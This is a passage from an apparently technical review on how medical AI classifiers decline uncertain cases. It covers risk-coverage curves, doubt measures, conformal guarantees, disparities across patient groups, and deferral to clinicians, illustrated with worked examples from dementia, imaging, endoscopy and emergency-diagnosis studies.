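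The last column shows the best possible result, in which the three misclassified patients are also the three most doubtful. If the doubt score were unrelated to the errors, using it would be like declining patients at random, and the error rate would stay at 30% on average, whatever the coverage.

In a small test group, a useless score can look good by luck. If the ten patients were ranked at random, there would be a 29% chance that the classifier was right about all of the first three. A researcher who chose a threshold at 30% coverage after seeing the results and reported "no errors" would therefore have very little evidence that the score works.

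### One number for the whole curve

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) summarizes the curve, and lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* calculates it as the average of the error rates at each step. For the ten patients, the AURC is 0.153, compared with 0.300 for random declining and 0.065 for the ideal ranking, so the model's doubt score achieves about 62% of the possible improvement over random declining.

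AURC averages the error rate over all levels of coverage, but a clinic needs to know the error rate at the coverage it will use. A clinic that can give extra tests to one patient in five, for example, needs the error rate at 80% coverage. AURC also depends on how many errors the model makes overall, so a low value may reflect an easy task rather than a good doubt score.

*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) criticizes AURC for giving too much weight to errors made with high confidence. If the model had been wrong about the first patient instead of the fourth, AURC would rise from 0.153 to 0.337, which is worse than random. But the doubt score would still be somewhat useful, because the wrong prediction would be more doubtful than the correct one in 62% of pairs.

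The paper's alternative measure divides the number of errors by the total number of patients, including those the model declined to classify. The altered ranking scores 0.125 on this measure, better than the 0.150 for a random ranking.

Both measures usually count every error equally. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines selective risk so that it can use any measure of harm. A clinic that considers missing a patient who progresses to dementia five times as bad as a false alarm could weight the errors that way when computing the curve, and might then prefer a different model.

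### A better ranking with worse probabilities

Albzour and Lam compared a single neural network with an ensemble that averages the probabilities from two networks. They tested both on 917 images of cells from cervical smears, each labelled normal or abnormal.

| | One network | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal cells missed | 10 | 14 |
| False alarms | 21 | 11 |
| AURC | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |
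| Coverage before the first error | 18.3% | 72.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.025 | 0.034 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the model's confidence and the share of predictions that were right. The ensemble had a higher calibration error but ranked its predictions better, with a lower AURC in all five rounds of testing.

This is possible because the curve depends only on the order of the patients, which can be right even when the probabilities are wrong. The researchers corrected each network's confidence with temperature scaling, a simpler version of Platt scaling that divides the network's raw scores by one number. With two classes, this scaling never changes the order of a single network's predictions. Rabanser traces the gap between a real curve and the ideal one to five sources of error, and shows that calibration alone cannot correct a bad ranking.

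A clinic that declines a fixed share of patients needs only a good ranking. If it sets cut-offs with Chow's rule, it also needs accurate probabilities.

The large difference in coverage before the first error depends on where one misclassified image falls in each ranking, so the difference in AURC is better evidence. But the ensemble missed more abnormal cells, and AURC doesn't take into account that this is the worse error in screening. About 74% of the images showed abnormal cells, whereas most smears in a real screening programme are normal.

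### Measures of doubt in deep learning

Researchers have several ways to measure how doubtful a neural network's prediction is:

- **Top-class probability.** The lower the probability of the predicted class, the greater the doubt.
- **Entropy.** This measures how widely the probability is spread over the classes, with the formula −Σ p log p.
- **Dropout.** The network classifies the same image many times with random parts switched off. If the answers vary, the prediction is doubtful.
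- **Test-time augmentation.** The network classifies slightly altered copies of the image, for example rotated or brightened ones.
- **Ensembles.** Several separately trained networks classify the image, and researchers measure how far they disagree or how uncertain their average is.
- **A learned selector.** Part of the network learns during training which cases to decline. The computer scientists Geifman and El-Yaniv introduced this approach in a system called SelectiveNet.

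With two classes, such as "will progress" and "stable", entropy and top-class probability rank patients' predictions by certainty in the same order. The rankings can differ when there are more classes. For example, probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0% have the same top value as 50%, 25% and 25%, but the entropy is 0.69 for the first set and 1.04 for the second.

Disagreement within an ensemble is a different kind of doubt from an average probability near 50%. Suppose two networks give one patient probabilities of 90% and 10%, and both give another patient 50%. The average is 50% for each patient, but only the first has a high disagreement score. A rule that relied on disagreement alone would treat the second patient as a clear case, although both networks rate the two outcomes as equally likely.

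The most elaborate methods are not reliably the best. *Beyond Accuracy* (Jebeli, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) compared most of these methods on more than 242,000 retinal photographs, covering three eye diseases, and found that none was best throughout. For one network's predictions of glaucoma, test-time augmentation gave an AURC of 0.042, against 0.078 for top-class probability and 0.106 for disagreement within an ensemble. But with another network, used to detect macular degeneration, test-time augmentation lowered the AUC from 0.883 to 0.810.

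The members of each ensemble shared most of one network and differed only in the final layer. Disagreement among fully separate networks would probably be more useful, but those networks would take much longer to train.

Dropout did well in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction for Architecture-Agnostic Brain Tumor* (2026), where a confidence score that takes less computation had failed. The model was about 98% accurate on the 95% of cases it answered. For a new medical task, top-class probability is a sensible starting point because it needs no extra computation, and a method that needs more should have to outperform it on the same patients.

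### Certifying a maximum error rate

Conformal prediction does not limit selective risk, but a separate sample of patients with known outcomes can provide such a limit:

1. Researchers fix the threshold before they look at the sample.
2. They apply the model and count the patients it classifies and the errors it makes among them.
3. They calculate the highest true error rate that is still plausible given so few errors.

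An error rate is usually considered plausible if a model with that rate would have at least a 5% chance of making as few errors as were observed. If the model makes no errors, 59 classified patients are enough to certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence. With two errors, it takes 124 patients, and with four, it takes 181.

These numbers include only classified patients. At 30% coverage, classifying 59 patients would require a sample of about 200.

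*Bayesian deep learning with selective inference for uncertainty-aware breast ultrasound classification* tested a model on too few scans to estimate its error rate precisely. The model classified 93.16% of 117 scans correctly. When allowed to decline, using thresholds set on other data, it classified 73 scans and was right about 97.26% of them. It made only two errors, but with so few scans the true error rate could be as high as about 8%. It would have classified 38 of the 44 declined scans correctly.

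Trying several thresholds on the same sample makes a lucky result more likely, so the test has to be stricter. A simple correction for ten thresholds raises the minimum from 59 error-free patients to 104. Albzour and Lam note in their review of earlier work that Geifman and El-Yaniv developed a method for deep networks that chooses a threshold and guarantees a maximum risk.

Even when researchers choose a threshold on separate data, they need a safety margin to certify its error rate. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) used a held-out set of skin images to choose thresholds for a target error rate of 10%. If researchers simply pick the point where the observed error rate reaches the target, the true rate will be above the target roughly half the time.

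The guarantee also assumes that future patients resemble the sample, and it covers only the average over everyone the model classifies.

### Brain tumours: 12 of 34 errors caught

*Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification* (Alshamlan, 2026) tested a model that sorts brain scans into three types of tumour or no tumour. The model declined to classify a scan if its highest class probability was below 60% or the entropy of its predicted probabilities was above 1.0.

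On 1,000 test images, the model made 34 errors when it had to classify everything. The rule declined 18 images, of which the model would have classified 12 wrongly and six correctly. The error rate among classified images fell from 3.40% to 2.24%. Declining 18 images at random would have left it at 3.40% on average, and declining 18 that the model would have got wrong would have reduced it to 1.63%. The rule therefore achieved about two-thirds of the improvement possible from declining 18 images.

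This is a good result for so few declined images, but 22 of the 34 errors remained. Declining at a lower level of doubt might have caught more. Alshamlan could not check this by drawing the full curve because the probabilities for individual images were no longer available.

The records also don't show which images Alshamlan used to choose the thresholds. If they were the test images, the result is probably too optimistic. The images have no patient identifiers, so several may come from the same person. That would make 1,000 images weaker evidence than 1,000 separate patients.

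Almost all the errors confused one type of tumour with another. The model labelled only one of the 860 tumour images as tumour-free. It is unknown whether the rule caught that error, which might matter more than all the others.

### Endoscopy: fewer false alarms, many missed abnormalities

Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, trained an ensemble of five networks to recognize polyps, inflammation and other abnormalities in images of the digestive tract. They trained it on 837 images with one resolution and tested it on 5,909 with other resolutions, to imitate a change of equipment.

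The AUC was 0.723, compared with 0.994 when they split the same collection at random. The small training set probably contributed to the drop, as the researchers acknowledge. They then let the ensemble decline the images with the highest entropy:

| | All images | Most confident 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Images classified | 5,909 | 1,477 |
| Accuracy | 68.3% | 85.2% |
| Specificity | 84.5% | 98.5% |
| Sensitivity | 46.1% | 61.1% |

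(Elsewhere, the paper gives the sensitivity for all images as 41.7%.)

The improvement in accuracy hides a serious problem with missed abnormalities. Judging from the figures, about 525 of the 1,477 confidently classified images showed an abnormality, and the ensemble missed about 204 of them. It raised only about 14 false alarms. About 18% of the images it confidently called normal were abnormal.

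A doctor who relied on these results would overlook many abnormalities, although the researchers write that abstention "reliably triages confident-normal cases". Their suggestion to choose the coverage to meet a minimum sensitivity is more sensible. On these data, sensitivity was far too low for screening even when the classifier declined three-quarters of the images.

Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues also tried other measures of doubt, but the choice made little difference. At 25% coverage, accuracy was 84.3% with the top-class probability from a single network, 84.7% with disagreement among the five networks and 85.2% with entropy. Recalibration reduced the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.036 but left the AUC at 0.723.

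The researchers point out that the images the ensemble classifies are easier, so 85.2% is not directly comparable with the accuracy on all images. The mix of patients changes too. By the same arithmetic, about 42% of all test images showed an abnormality, but only about 36% of those the ensemble classified.

A fair comparison of software with doctors would measure both on the same patients. If a model is 95% accurate on the easiest half of patients and doctors are 90% accurate on all patients, the doctors may still be more accurate on that half.

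### Chest X-rays: declining one finding at a time

A model that looks for several diseases can decline to answer about one and still answer about the others. *AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in *Scientific Reports* that tried this on chest X-rays with four target findings. The model declined to answer about a finding when the entropy for that finding was above a limit.

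At 70% coverage, the balanced error, which is the average of the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, fell by 25% to 36%, depending on the finding. Balanced accuracy rose by only 7 to 9 percentage points, so the remaining balanced error must have been at least 12%. The average also doesn't show whether the model missed fewer abnormalities or mainly raised fewer false alarms, a distinction that was crucial in the endoscopy study.

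The model may save less work than it seems to. A coverage of 70% means that radiologists have to check 30% of the findings, but those findings could be spread over many more than 30% of the X-rays. If the model had a 30% chance of declining each of the four findings on an X-ray, independently of the others, about 76% of X-rays would have at least one for a radiologist to check. The share of X-rays that need no human reading would be more useful to a hospital.

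Yesil writes that the improvement also held when the model was trained on one database and tested on another. This is encouraging after the poor result on endoscopy images from a different source.

### When AUC falls but errors do too

Declining can also make a model's measured performance worse. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition*, studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients. Their main model combined chest X-rays with data from health records. Its AUC was 0.739 when it classified every patient, but averaged 0.705 when it could decline different shares of them.

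The researchers attribute the drop to poor calibration within each class. The models often assigned low confidence to correct predictions and high confidence to wrong ones, especially for rare conditions. This problem was hidden because the average calibration error across all conditions was low.

However, a lower AUC among the remaining patients does not prove that declining increased the number of errors. Suppose 10 of 100 patients have a condition. A model gives 20 patients a probability of 40%, and 8 of them have it. It gives the other 80 a probability of 2.5%, and 2 of them have it. The model predicts "no" for everyone because no probability reaches 50%.

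| | Everyone classified | 20 most doubtful declined |
|---|---|---|
| Patients classified | 100 | 80 |
| Errors | 10 | 2 |
| Error rate | 10% | 2.5% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.50 |

The model declined exactly the patients with the highest risk, which is what a doctor would want. The AUC fell to 0.5, the level of chance, only because the remaining 80 patients all had the same probability. In the dementia studies, the AUC rose as people with mid-range scores were excluded. The AUC depends on which patients remain as well as how good the model is, so a study should report the errors themselves.

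Lechuga López and colleagues also tried giving rare conditions more weight during training. This raised the average AUC with declining from 0.705 to 0.764 but more than doubled the calibration error, so again one measure improved while the other worsened.

### Language models that answer medical questions

A large language model can write "I'm not sure", but it may not do so when it should. Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Abstain*, tested this on multiple-choice questions from two medical collections, one of which comes from licensing exams. They used four versions of each question:

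- the original
- the original with an added option to abstain
- a version with key details removed
- a version with key details removed and an option to abstain

Even highly accurate models often answered when they should have abstained. Offering the option to abstain had a much larger effect on the models' uncertainty than removing essential information did. Larger models, worked examples and instructions to reason step by step made little difference.

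This pattern is worrying because missing information is a good reason to decline, and an extra option is not. It may come partly from how the researchers measured uncertainty. They counted the answers in each conformal prediction set, and an extra option leaves room for a larger set. Another language model chose which details to remove, so some of the altered questions may still have been answerable. The tests included older models such as GPT-4.1, and newer ones may behave differently.

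A good model would abstain often when key details are missing and rarely when the question is complete, so its overall abstention rate is not enough to judge it.

Kesmen, Elhassan and colleagues (2026), in *MOBAYES*, took the decision away from the language model altogether. In their system, the language model only talks to the patient and turns the answers into structured data, such as "fever: yes, likely". A separate statistical program then works as follows:

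1. It starts with a probability for each disease on a fixed list.
2. It chooses the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, and the language model puts this question to the patient.
3. It updates the probabilities after each answer.
4. It names a disease once the probability reaches a threshold, and abstains if it runs out of questions first.

The threshold lets a clinic choose the balance between coverage and errors, and anyone can inspect the probabilities behind a decision. Kesmen and colleagues report that the system made better diagnoses than language models working alone, even when a language model had supplied all of the system's medical knowledge in advance. One language model that reasoned step by step was right in only 55% of the cases in which it gave a diagnosis.

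These patients were simulated. The separate program makes the same independence assumption as naive Bayes, so its probabilities may be overconfident. It could also give a confident diagnosis to a patient whose disease is not on the list.

### Where the unclassified patients go in the results

The same test can make declining look helpful or harmful, depending on how researchers count unclassified patients. An earlier version of Alshamlan's paper reported that the model's accuracy fell from 96.6% before declining to 96.0% after, but the lower figure was calculated by counting all 18 declined images as wrong. Among the images the model did classify, accuracy was 97.8%.

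The effect can be much larger when a test declines more often. The Lumipulse blood test for amyloid had an indeterminate result for 98 of 499 people, 49 of whom had amyloid. The FDA's summary gives enough detail to calculate sensitivity and specificity in four ways:

| Indeterminate results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 97.6% | 90.8% |
| Counted as positive | 98.0% | 72.5% |
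| Counted as negative | 78.8% | 92.6% |
| Counted as wrong | 78.8% | 72.5% |

The right way to count indeterminate results depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Leaving them out shows how far a doctor can trust a clear result. Counting them as positive is appropriate if everyone with an indeterminate result gets the same follow-up as people who test positive. Counting them as wrong shows how many people in each group get a clear, correct result.

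STARD 2015, a checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, calls for researchers to report how they handled indeterminate results. The FDA's 2007 statistical guidance on diagnostic tests advises manufacturers not to leave equivocal results out of their calculations.

The simplest way to meet both requests is to report a table that counts positive, negative and unclassified results separately for patients with and without the disease. Readers can then calculate the figures they need. For a model that predicts dementia, the table would show how many unclassified people later developed dementia.

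## Why an average guarantee can fail a group or a hospital

A guarantee can hold over all patients and still fail badly for some of them. Suppose a conformal predictor gives prediction sets to 1,000 patients at an error level of 0.10, and 100 of the patients belong to a minority group:

| | Patients | Sets containing the true class | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 900 | 840 | 93.3% |
| Minority | 100 | 60 | 60.0% |
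| Everyone | 1,000 | 900 | 90.0% |

The overall coverage exactly matches the guarantee, but the sets miss the true class for 40 of the 100 minority patients. Coverage among majority patients only has to be slightly above 90% to make up for this.

An average guarantee allows a higher error rate in a smaller group. If a group makes up a share π of patients and the error level is α, the group's prediction sets can miss the true class at most α/π of the time, which happens when every miss falls in that group. With an error level of 0.10, the limit is 20% for a group that makes up half of all patients and 100% for one that makes up a tenth.

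An average guarantee can also fail patients with a particular disease. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, tested prediction sets on images of seven skin conditions. The sets met the overall target only because they included the right answer more often than necessary for ordinary moles, a frequent class. They fell below the target for all the other conditions, including melanoma.

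### Forecasts for people at high risk of Alzheimer's disease

In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem in forecasts of Alzheimer's disease. Their models used data from a single visit to predict a person's protein levels, brain measurements and cognitive scores up to four years later, with a conformal band around each forecast. The study included 400 people from the ADNI cohort and 658 from OASIS-3.

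The bands met their target on average, but fell short by an average of 6.1 percentage points in groups with high genetic risk or more severe disease. Groups defined by sex, age, education or race had no shortfall on average, but the bands were about 5 points short for people aged 80 and over, and up to 9 points short for people with little education.

The paper's abstract reports that population-wide bands fell short for high-risk groups in 57 of 68 comparisons, but the detailed results suggest a lower number. For one of the two forecasting models, these bands were above the target or within a percentage point of it in at least half of the comparisons. The 57 probably include failures by bands calibrated separately for each group.

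Zhong and colleagues identify two causes. One is that a group can be too small to calibrate. If a band is as wide as the largest error among n earlier people, it will contain a new person's values with probability n/(n + 1). With four people that is 80%, and it takes 19 to reach 95%. They tried the standard remedy for unequal validity, separate bands for a group, on people with two copies of APOE4, a gene variant that greatly raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease. This made the inequality much worse. The separate bands had a target of 95% but were right at only 58% of visits, while the population-wide bands were right at 96%.

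The other cause is that some groups are harder to predict, and more data doesn't fix this. Large forecasting errors are more common in people with advanced disease, so a band wide enough for the population as a whole is too narrow for them. Among people with the worst scores on a dementia rating scale, population-wide bands meant to contain the true value 90% of the time did so at 82.5% of visits. The researchers' correction raised this to 90% but made the bands about twice as wide. In a two-class problem, the equivalent of wider bands would be more unclassified patients.

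### When declining widens the gap between groups

Selective risk is also an average over patients, and it can fall while one group's error rate rises. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) reports this effect in tests on photographs, text and chest X-rays. It happens when a model makes its mistakes about a group with high confidence, because a stricter threshold then removes the group's correct predictions first.

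The numbers in this example are made up:

| | Group A | Group B | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors with forced prediction | 90 (10%) | 40 (40%) | 130 (13%) |
| Patients classified after declining | 600 | 50 | 650 |
| Errors among those classified | 15 (2.5%) | 30 (60%) | 45 (6.9%) |

Declining nearly halves the overall error rate but raises the error rate in group B from 40% to 60%. The model declined to classify 50 patients in this group, 40 of whom it would have classified correctly.

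Jones and colleagues compared real classifiers with a neutral benchmark, which keeps the same total numbers of right and wrong predictions as the classifier but chooses them at random, regardless of group. In the example, the benchmark would lower group B's error rate to about 25%. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the benchmark on the group for which they were initially least accurate.

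The researchers explain the effect with the margin, which equals the model's confidence when it is right and minus its confidence when it is wrong. At a threshold τ, the model is right about patients with a margin of at least τ, wrong about those at −τ or below, and declines to classify the rest. Suppose the margins in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If a group's average margin is 1, accuracy among classified patients rises from 84% with no threshold to 96% at τ = 1. If the average is −0.5, it falls from 31% to 18%. For bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, declining always raises accuracy in a group that starts above 50% and always lowers it in one that starts below.

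Declining to answer can improve accuracy in every group and still widen the gap between groups. In a test of whether one sentence follows from another, a model declined half of all cases. Its accuracy on the cases it answered rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next worst.

The medical test was to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) on chest X-rays. Doctors often drain the fluid through a tube, so a model can learn to detect tubes and other devices instead of fluid. It then tends to miss effusion in people without a device, who matter most because they may not have been diagnosed or treated yet. Their X-rays made up only 5,467 of the 112,100 training images.

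As the model declined more X-rays, its overall accuracy rose. Accuracy for people with effusion and no device rose slightly, then fell, and was always well below the neutral benchmark. The researchers had selected the training images so that effusion and devices went together 90% of the time, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary hospital data.

Training the model to do well on the group where it performed worst largely solved the problem. Declining to answer then improved accuracy in that group at close to the benchmark rate. But someone must label the groups before this kind of training, and a hospital may not know that chest tubes are the source of the problem.

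### What recent medical studies add

Recent medical studies show that the conditions for this effect are common, though they provide less evidence of the effect itself. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a chest X-ray model on 48 findings. The rate of missed findings differed by more than 5 percentage points between women and men for 31 findings, and by more than 20 points between people over 80 and those aged 18 to 40 for 45 findings. Some of these differences are based on few patients. For example, the finding with an age gap of 100% appeared in only 163 images.

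A group can also lose out by getting fewer predictions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that abstention can amplify existing disparities when a model's uncertainty is concentrated among under-represented groups. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026), a study of ordinary photographs, proves that groups have equal coverage at every threshold only if the confidence score is statistically independent of group. A group's error rate may be low because the model declined to answer for most of its members, so a study should report both coverage and selective risk for each group.

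*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) also recommends reporting results by sensitive attributes such as race or sex. It warns that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to turn away people it would rather not serve.

Reporting results by age and sex may still miss the group on which a model performs worst. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) used software to search for groups of medical images on which a model did unusually badly or well. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups it found, a wider spread than across groups defined by recorded patient details. Some of the spread may have come from differences in how common the disease was.

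Guarantees for each disease are averages too. Bi and colleagues tried one rule that lists possible diagnoses for each record. For healthy people, the list included the right category in 90.7% of records, just above the 90% target. Among the records with the most missing information, the figure was 81.0%.

### Nine causes of abdominal pain

Wu and Rus (2026), in *Safe to Stop?*, report selective risk separately for each disease. They studied a language model that diagnoses emergency patients with abdominal pain and can request tests. A separate program estimates the risk that the current diagnosis is wrong, then accepts the diagnosis, lets the model request another test, or defers.

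The researchers required an error rate of at most 25% among accepted diagnoses and a coverage of at least 70%. In a test on the records of 367 patients, the system met both targets easily. It diagnosed 288 of them (78.5%) and was wrong about 47 of those (16.3%). The errors were very unevenly spread:

| True diagnosis | Patients | Diagnosed | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appendicitis | 89 | 85 | 3 | 3.5% |
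| Bowel obstruction | 51 | 42 | 2 | 4.8% |
| Biliary disease | 61 | 41 | 3 | 7.3% |
| Renal colic | 10 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% |
| Urinary infection | 33 | 25 | 4 | 16.0% |
| Gastroenteritis or colitis | 44 | 32 | 6 | 18.8% |
| Pancreatitis | 36 | 27 | 9 | 33.3% |
| Diverticulitis | 26 | 18 | 9 | 50.0% |
| Nonspecific pain | 17 | 10 | 10 | 100.0% |

The system declined more often when it was more likely to be wrong. It left 31% of people with diverticulitis undiagnosed, compared with 4% of those with appendicitis. Even so, half of the diagnoses it gave to people with diverticulitis were wrong.

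These error rates are grouped by the true diagnosis, which a doctor doesn't know in advance. They show how often the system misdiagnosed people with diverticulitis, but not how often it was wrong when its answer was "diverticulitis".

Most of the groups are also too small to support firm conclusions. With 9 errors among 18 patients, the true error rate for diverticulitis could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 74%.

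Small groups are even harder to certify as safe. Suppose each disease had to meet the 25% limit separately. A system with a true error rate of 25% has a 10% chance of being right about eight patients in a row, so the renal colic group, with only eight patients, could not pass at the usual 5% standard even if the system made no errors. A single test would need at least 11 patients, all diagnosed correctly. Running nine tests requires a correction, as testing several thresholds does, and this raises the minimum to 19. The diverticulitis group had 18 diagnosed patients, so it would fail even if the system had been right about all of them.

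With a stricter limit of 5%, each disease would need 102 error-free diagnoses, more than any of the nine groups had. Collecting that many people with diverticulitis would require about 2,100 emergency patients, and a single error would raise the number.

Wu and Rus write that groups without enough patients "should be reported as unsupported rather than safe". They also describe all their results as exploratory, because they had seen the test patients' diagnoses while developing the method.

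### New clinics and changed prevalence

A hospital is also a group, and a model may be built without data from the hospital that wants to use it. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumour-detection model on tissue images from three clinics and tested it on images from two others. The prediction sets left out the true class more often than the error level allowed.

The guarantee also failed when the researchers used images from the original clinics but changed the proportion of images with tumours. This can happen because the error rate often differs between classes. In the earlier example, the sets missed the true class for 2% of stable patients and about 29% of progressors. If the share of progressors increased from 30% to 60%, the overall error rate would rise from 10% to about 18%, even though the error rate within each class stayed the same.

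Class-conditional sets avoid this problem as long as the mix of patients within each class stays the same. That may be why Bondade's sets stayed reliable when the share of progressors fell from 50.6% to about 18%. As Mehrtens and colleagues suggest, a clinic that knows its prevalence from past records can also reweight the calibration patients to match it, without collecting new data.

Reweighting by prevalence can't correct for a new scanner, because the scanner changes the images. The researchers restored validity at the new clinics by recalibrating the predictor on 1,000 images from those clinics. Every new site would need its own images with confirmed diagnoses, and the researchers note that such data might be better used to improve the model.

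### Unfamiliar prostate tissue

In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested whether conformal prediction could detect unfamiliar conditions. They trained a model to detect cancer in prostate biopsies from a Swedish screening trial and used a class-conditional predictor at a confidence level of 99.9%. Biopsies whose prediction sets contained both "benign" and "cancer" went to a pathologist.

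| | Familiar tissue | Rare tissue types |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies | 794 | 179 |
| Errors with forced prediction | 14 (2%) | 44 (25%) |
| Declined | 175 (22%) | 143 (80%) |
| Errors after declining | 1 | 3 |

On familiar tissue, declining worked very well. Declining 175 biopsies at random would have left about 11 errors, and the predictor left one.

The second group contained rare cancers and harmless tissue that looks like cancer. The predictor declined most of these biopsies, as it should with unfamiliar cases, but it also declined many that the model would have classified correctly. If the three remaining errors were among the original 44, the model would have been right about 102 of the 143 declined biopsies. The predictor did not correctly clear any of the harmless look-alikes.

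The 99.9% level is also higher than the calibration data can support. With the standard formula for conformal p-values, ruling out a class at that level requires at least 999 earlier cases of that class, but the researchers had only 471 benign and 366 cancerous biopsies. They appear to have left the new biopsy out of the p-value calculation, which allows p-values of zero. The method can then guarantee only that the error rate is at most about 0.2% for benign biopsies and 0.3% for cancers, rather than 0.1%. The observed error rate, 1 in 794, is consistent with both the 0.1% limit and these higher ones.

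Letting the model decline to answer did not keep it reliable when the scanner changed. The researchers scanned 449 slides on two machines, trained the model on images from one machine and tested it on images from the other. Although the tissue was identical, at every error level the prediction sets missed the true class more often than that level allowed. The same happened with slides from two other laboratories.

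The researchers could detect the problem quickly with a statistical test that compared the predictions for new slides with those for the calibration slides. It took 49 slides to detect the new scanner, and 10 and 12 to detect the two other laboratories. A hospital could run a check like this before it starts using a model. The test only shows that conditions have changed, so someone still has to recalibrate the model.

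### The price of protecting each group

Setting a separate threshold for each class or group is the most direct remedy, but the number of groups grows quickly. Two outcomes, two sexes, three age bands and four hospitals make 48 combinations. An error level of 0.05 requires at least 19 calibration patients in each, or 912 in total even if all the combinations were equally common. The 259 people whom Korolev and colleagues studied would provide about five per combination. No method can guarantee validity for every individual patient without further assumptions about the data.

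*Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) tries to avoid defining groups in advance by grouping patients whose scores show similar patterns of uncertainty. In its tests on hospital records, standard conformal prediction met its 90% coverage target overall but fell short for several clinically important groups. Better coverage for these groups generally came with larger prediction sets.

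Akhtar and Tanveer show how far reliability for one disease can fall below the average. They moved vision-language models, which learn to match images with text, from one collection of skin images to another. With an existing conformal method, one model's sets of possible diagnoses contained the right one for 96.4% of images overall, but for only 77.0% of images of actinic keratosis, a patch of sun-damaged skin that can become cancerous.

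The paper's own method first uses a separate group of patients to find the classes that are likely to fall short, then sets a different threshold for each of them. This raised the figure for actinic keratosis to 97.0%, but the average set grew from 5.95 to 6.27 of the seven possible diagnoses, and the system declined to answer for 20% of images.

The results were worse on photographs taken with ordinary cameras, where there were five possible diagnoses. Averaged over four models, the sets contained 4.99 of the five, and the system declined 32% of images. The sets almost always contained the right diagnosis, but a dermatologist could learn practically nothing from them. Akhtar and Tanveer conclude that thresholds can't make up for a model that can't distinguish the diseases.

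Recalibration and monitoring are especially slow for dementia, because a memory clinic has to wait years to learn which patients progressed. In the meantime, the clinic can track the share of patients left unclassified in each group, but that share may stay the same while errors increase.

A clinic needs about 70 patients with known outcomes to reliably detect a fall in validity from 90% to 80%. To detect the same fall in a group that makes up a tenth of its patients, it would have to follow about 700 people, twice as many as in the whole INTERCEPTOR project. If the prognosis covers three years, the warning would come at least three years late.

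## What happens to the patients left unclassified

When a model leaves a patient unclassified, somebody still has to decide what to do. Most research on abstention doesn't cover that decision. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* criticises studies of medical language models for measuring whether a model abstains without distinguishing between the possible next steps. Passing the patient to a clinician only helps if the clinician has time and would do better than the model.

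### Declining and deferring

A model that declines whenever it is unsure takes only its own chance of error into account. A good rule for deferral also considers the clinician's chance of error, and the two rules can lead to different decisions. Suppose a model refers a patient to a clinician whenever it is less than 70% sure. If it is 60% sure and the clinician would be right only half the time, it refers the patient even though its own answer is more likely to be right. If it is 90% sure and the clinician would be right 98% of the time, it gives its own answer when it should refer the patient.

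In the earlier example of 100 patients, the model declined 30 and would have been wrong about 12 of them. Suppose a clinician would also be wrong about 20 of the 100 patients, and that the 30 declined patients divide like this:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model would be right | 15 | 3 |
| Model would be wrong | 3 | 9 |

The clinician is wrong about 12 of the 30 patients, the same number as the model, because the clinician corrects three of the model's errors and adds three new ones. With the 8 errors among the 70 classified patients, the total is still 20, so the clinician's 30 assessments have not reduced the number of errors. If the clinician's errors were unrelated to the model's, the clinician would be wrong about only 6 of the 30, and the total would fall to 14.

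The gain from deferral is therefore the number of patients whom only the clinician gets right, minus the number whom only the model gets right. Choosing between the two can't help the nine patients whom both get wrong.

Overlap of this kind also occurs in practice. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) studied the task of detecting whether an animal is present in photographs from automatic wildlife cameras. Individual volunteers were right about 96.1% of the photographs and the AI model about 97.2%. Always choosing whichever of the two was right would have given 99.4%, so both were wrong about 0.6% of the photographs. If their errors had been unrelated, this figure would have been only about 0.1%.

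In dementia, many of the patients a model declines to classify could also be hard for doctors to classify, because doctors often have the same test scores and scans as the model. None of the dementia studies described earlier measured how well doctors predict the outcome for these patients.

A system can also learn when to hand over cases, an approach called learning to defer. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* compares this approach with a simple rule that defers the most uncertain cases. The task was to identify heart attacks from hospital discharge summaries. The simple rule did nearly as well as the best learned method, deferring 51% of patients rather than 49% to raise the F-measure from 0.74 to 0.90. An older learned method that ignored uncertainty did much worse. It deferred 55% of patients to reach 0.88, compared with 38%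 for the best method.

### CoDoC

CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), which Google researchers published in 2023, chooses between an existing diagnostic model and a clinician. It works as an add-on, so a hospital doesn't have to change the diagnostic model. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, list the three things it needs to learn about each past case:

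- the diagnostic model's score, from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease)
- the clinician's opinion
- the truth, for example from a biopsy

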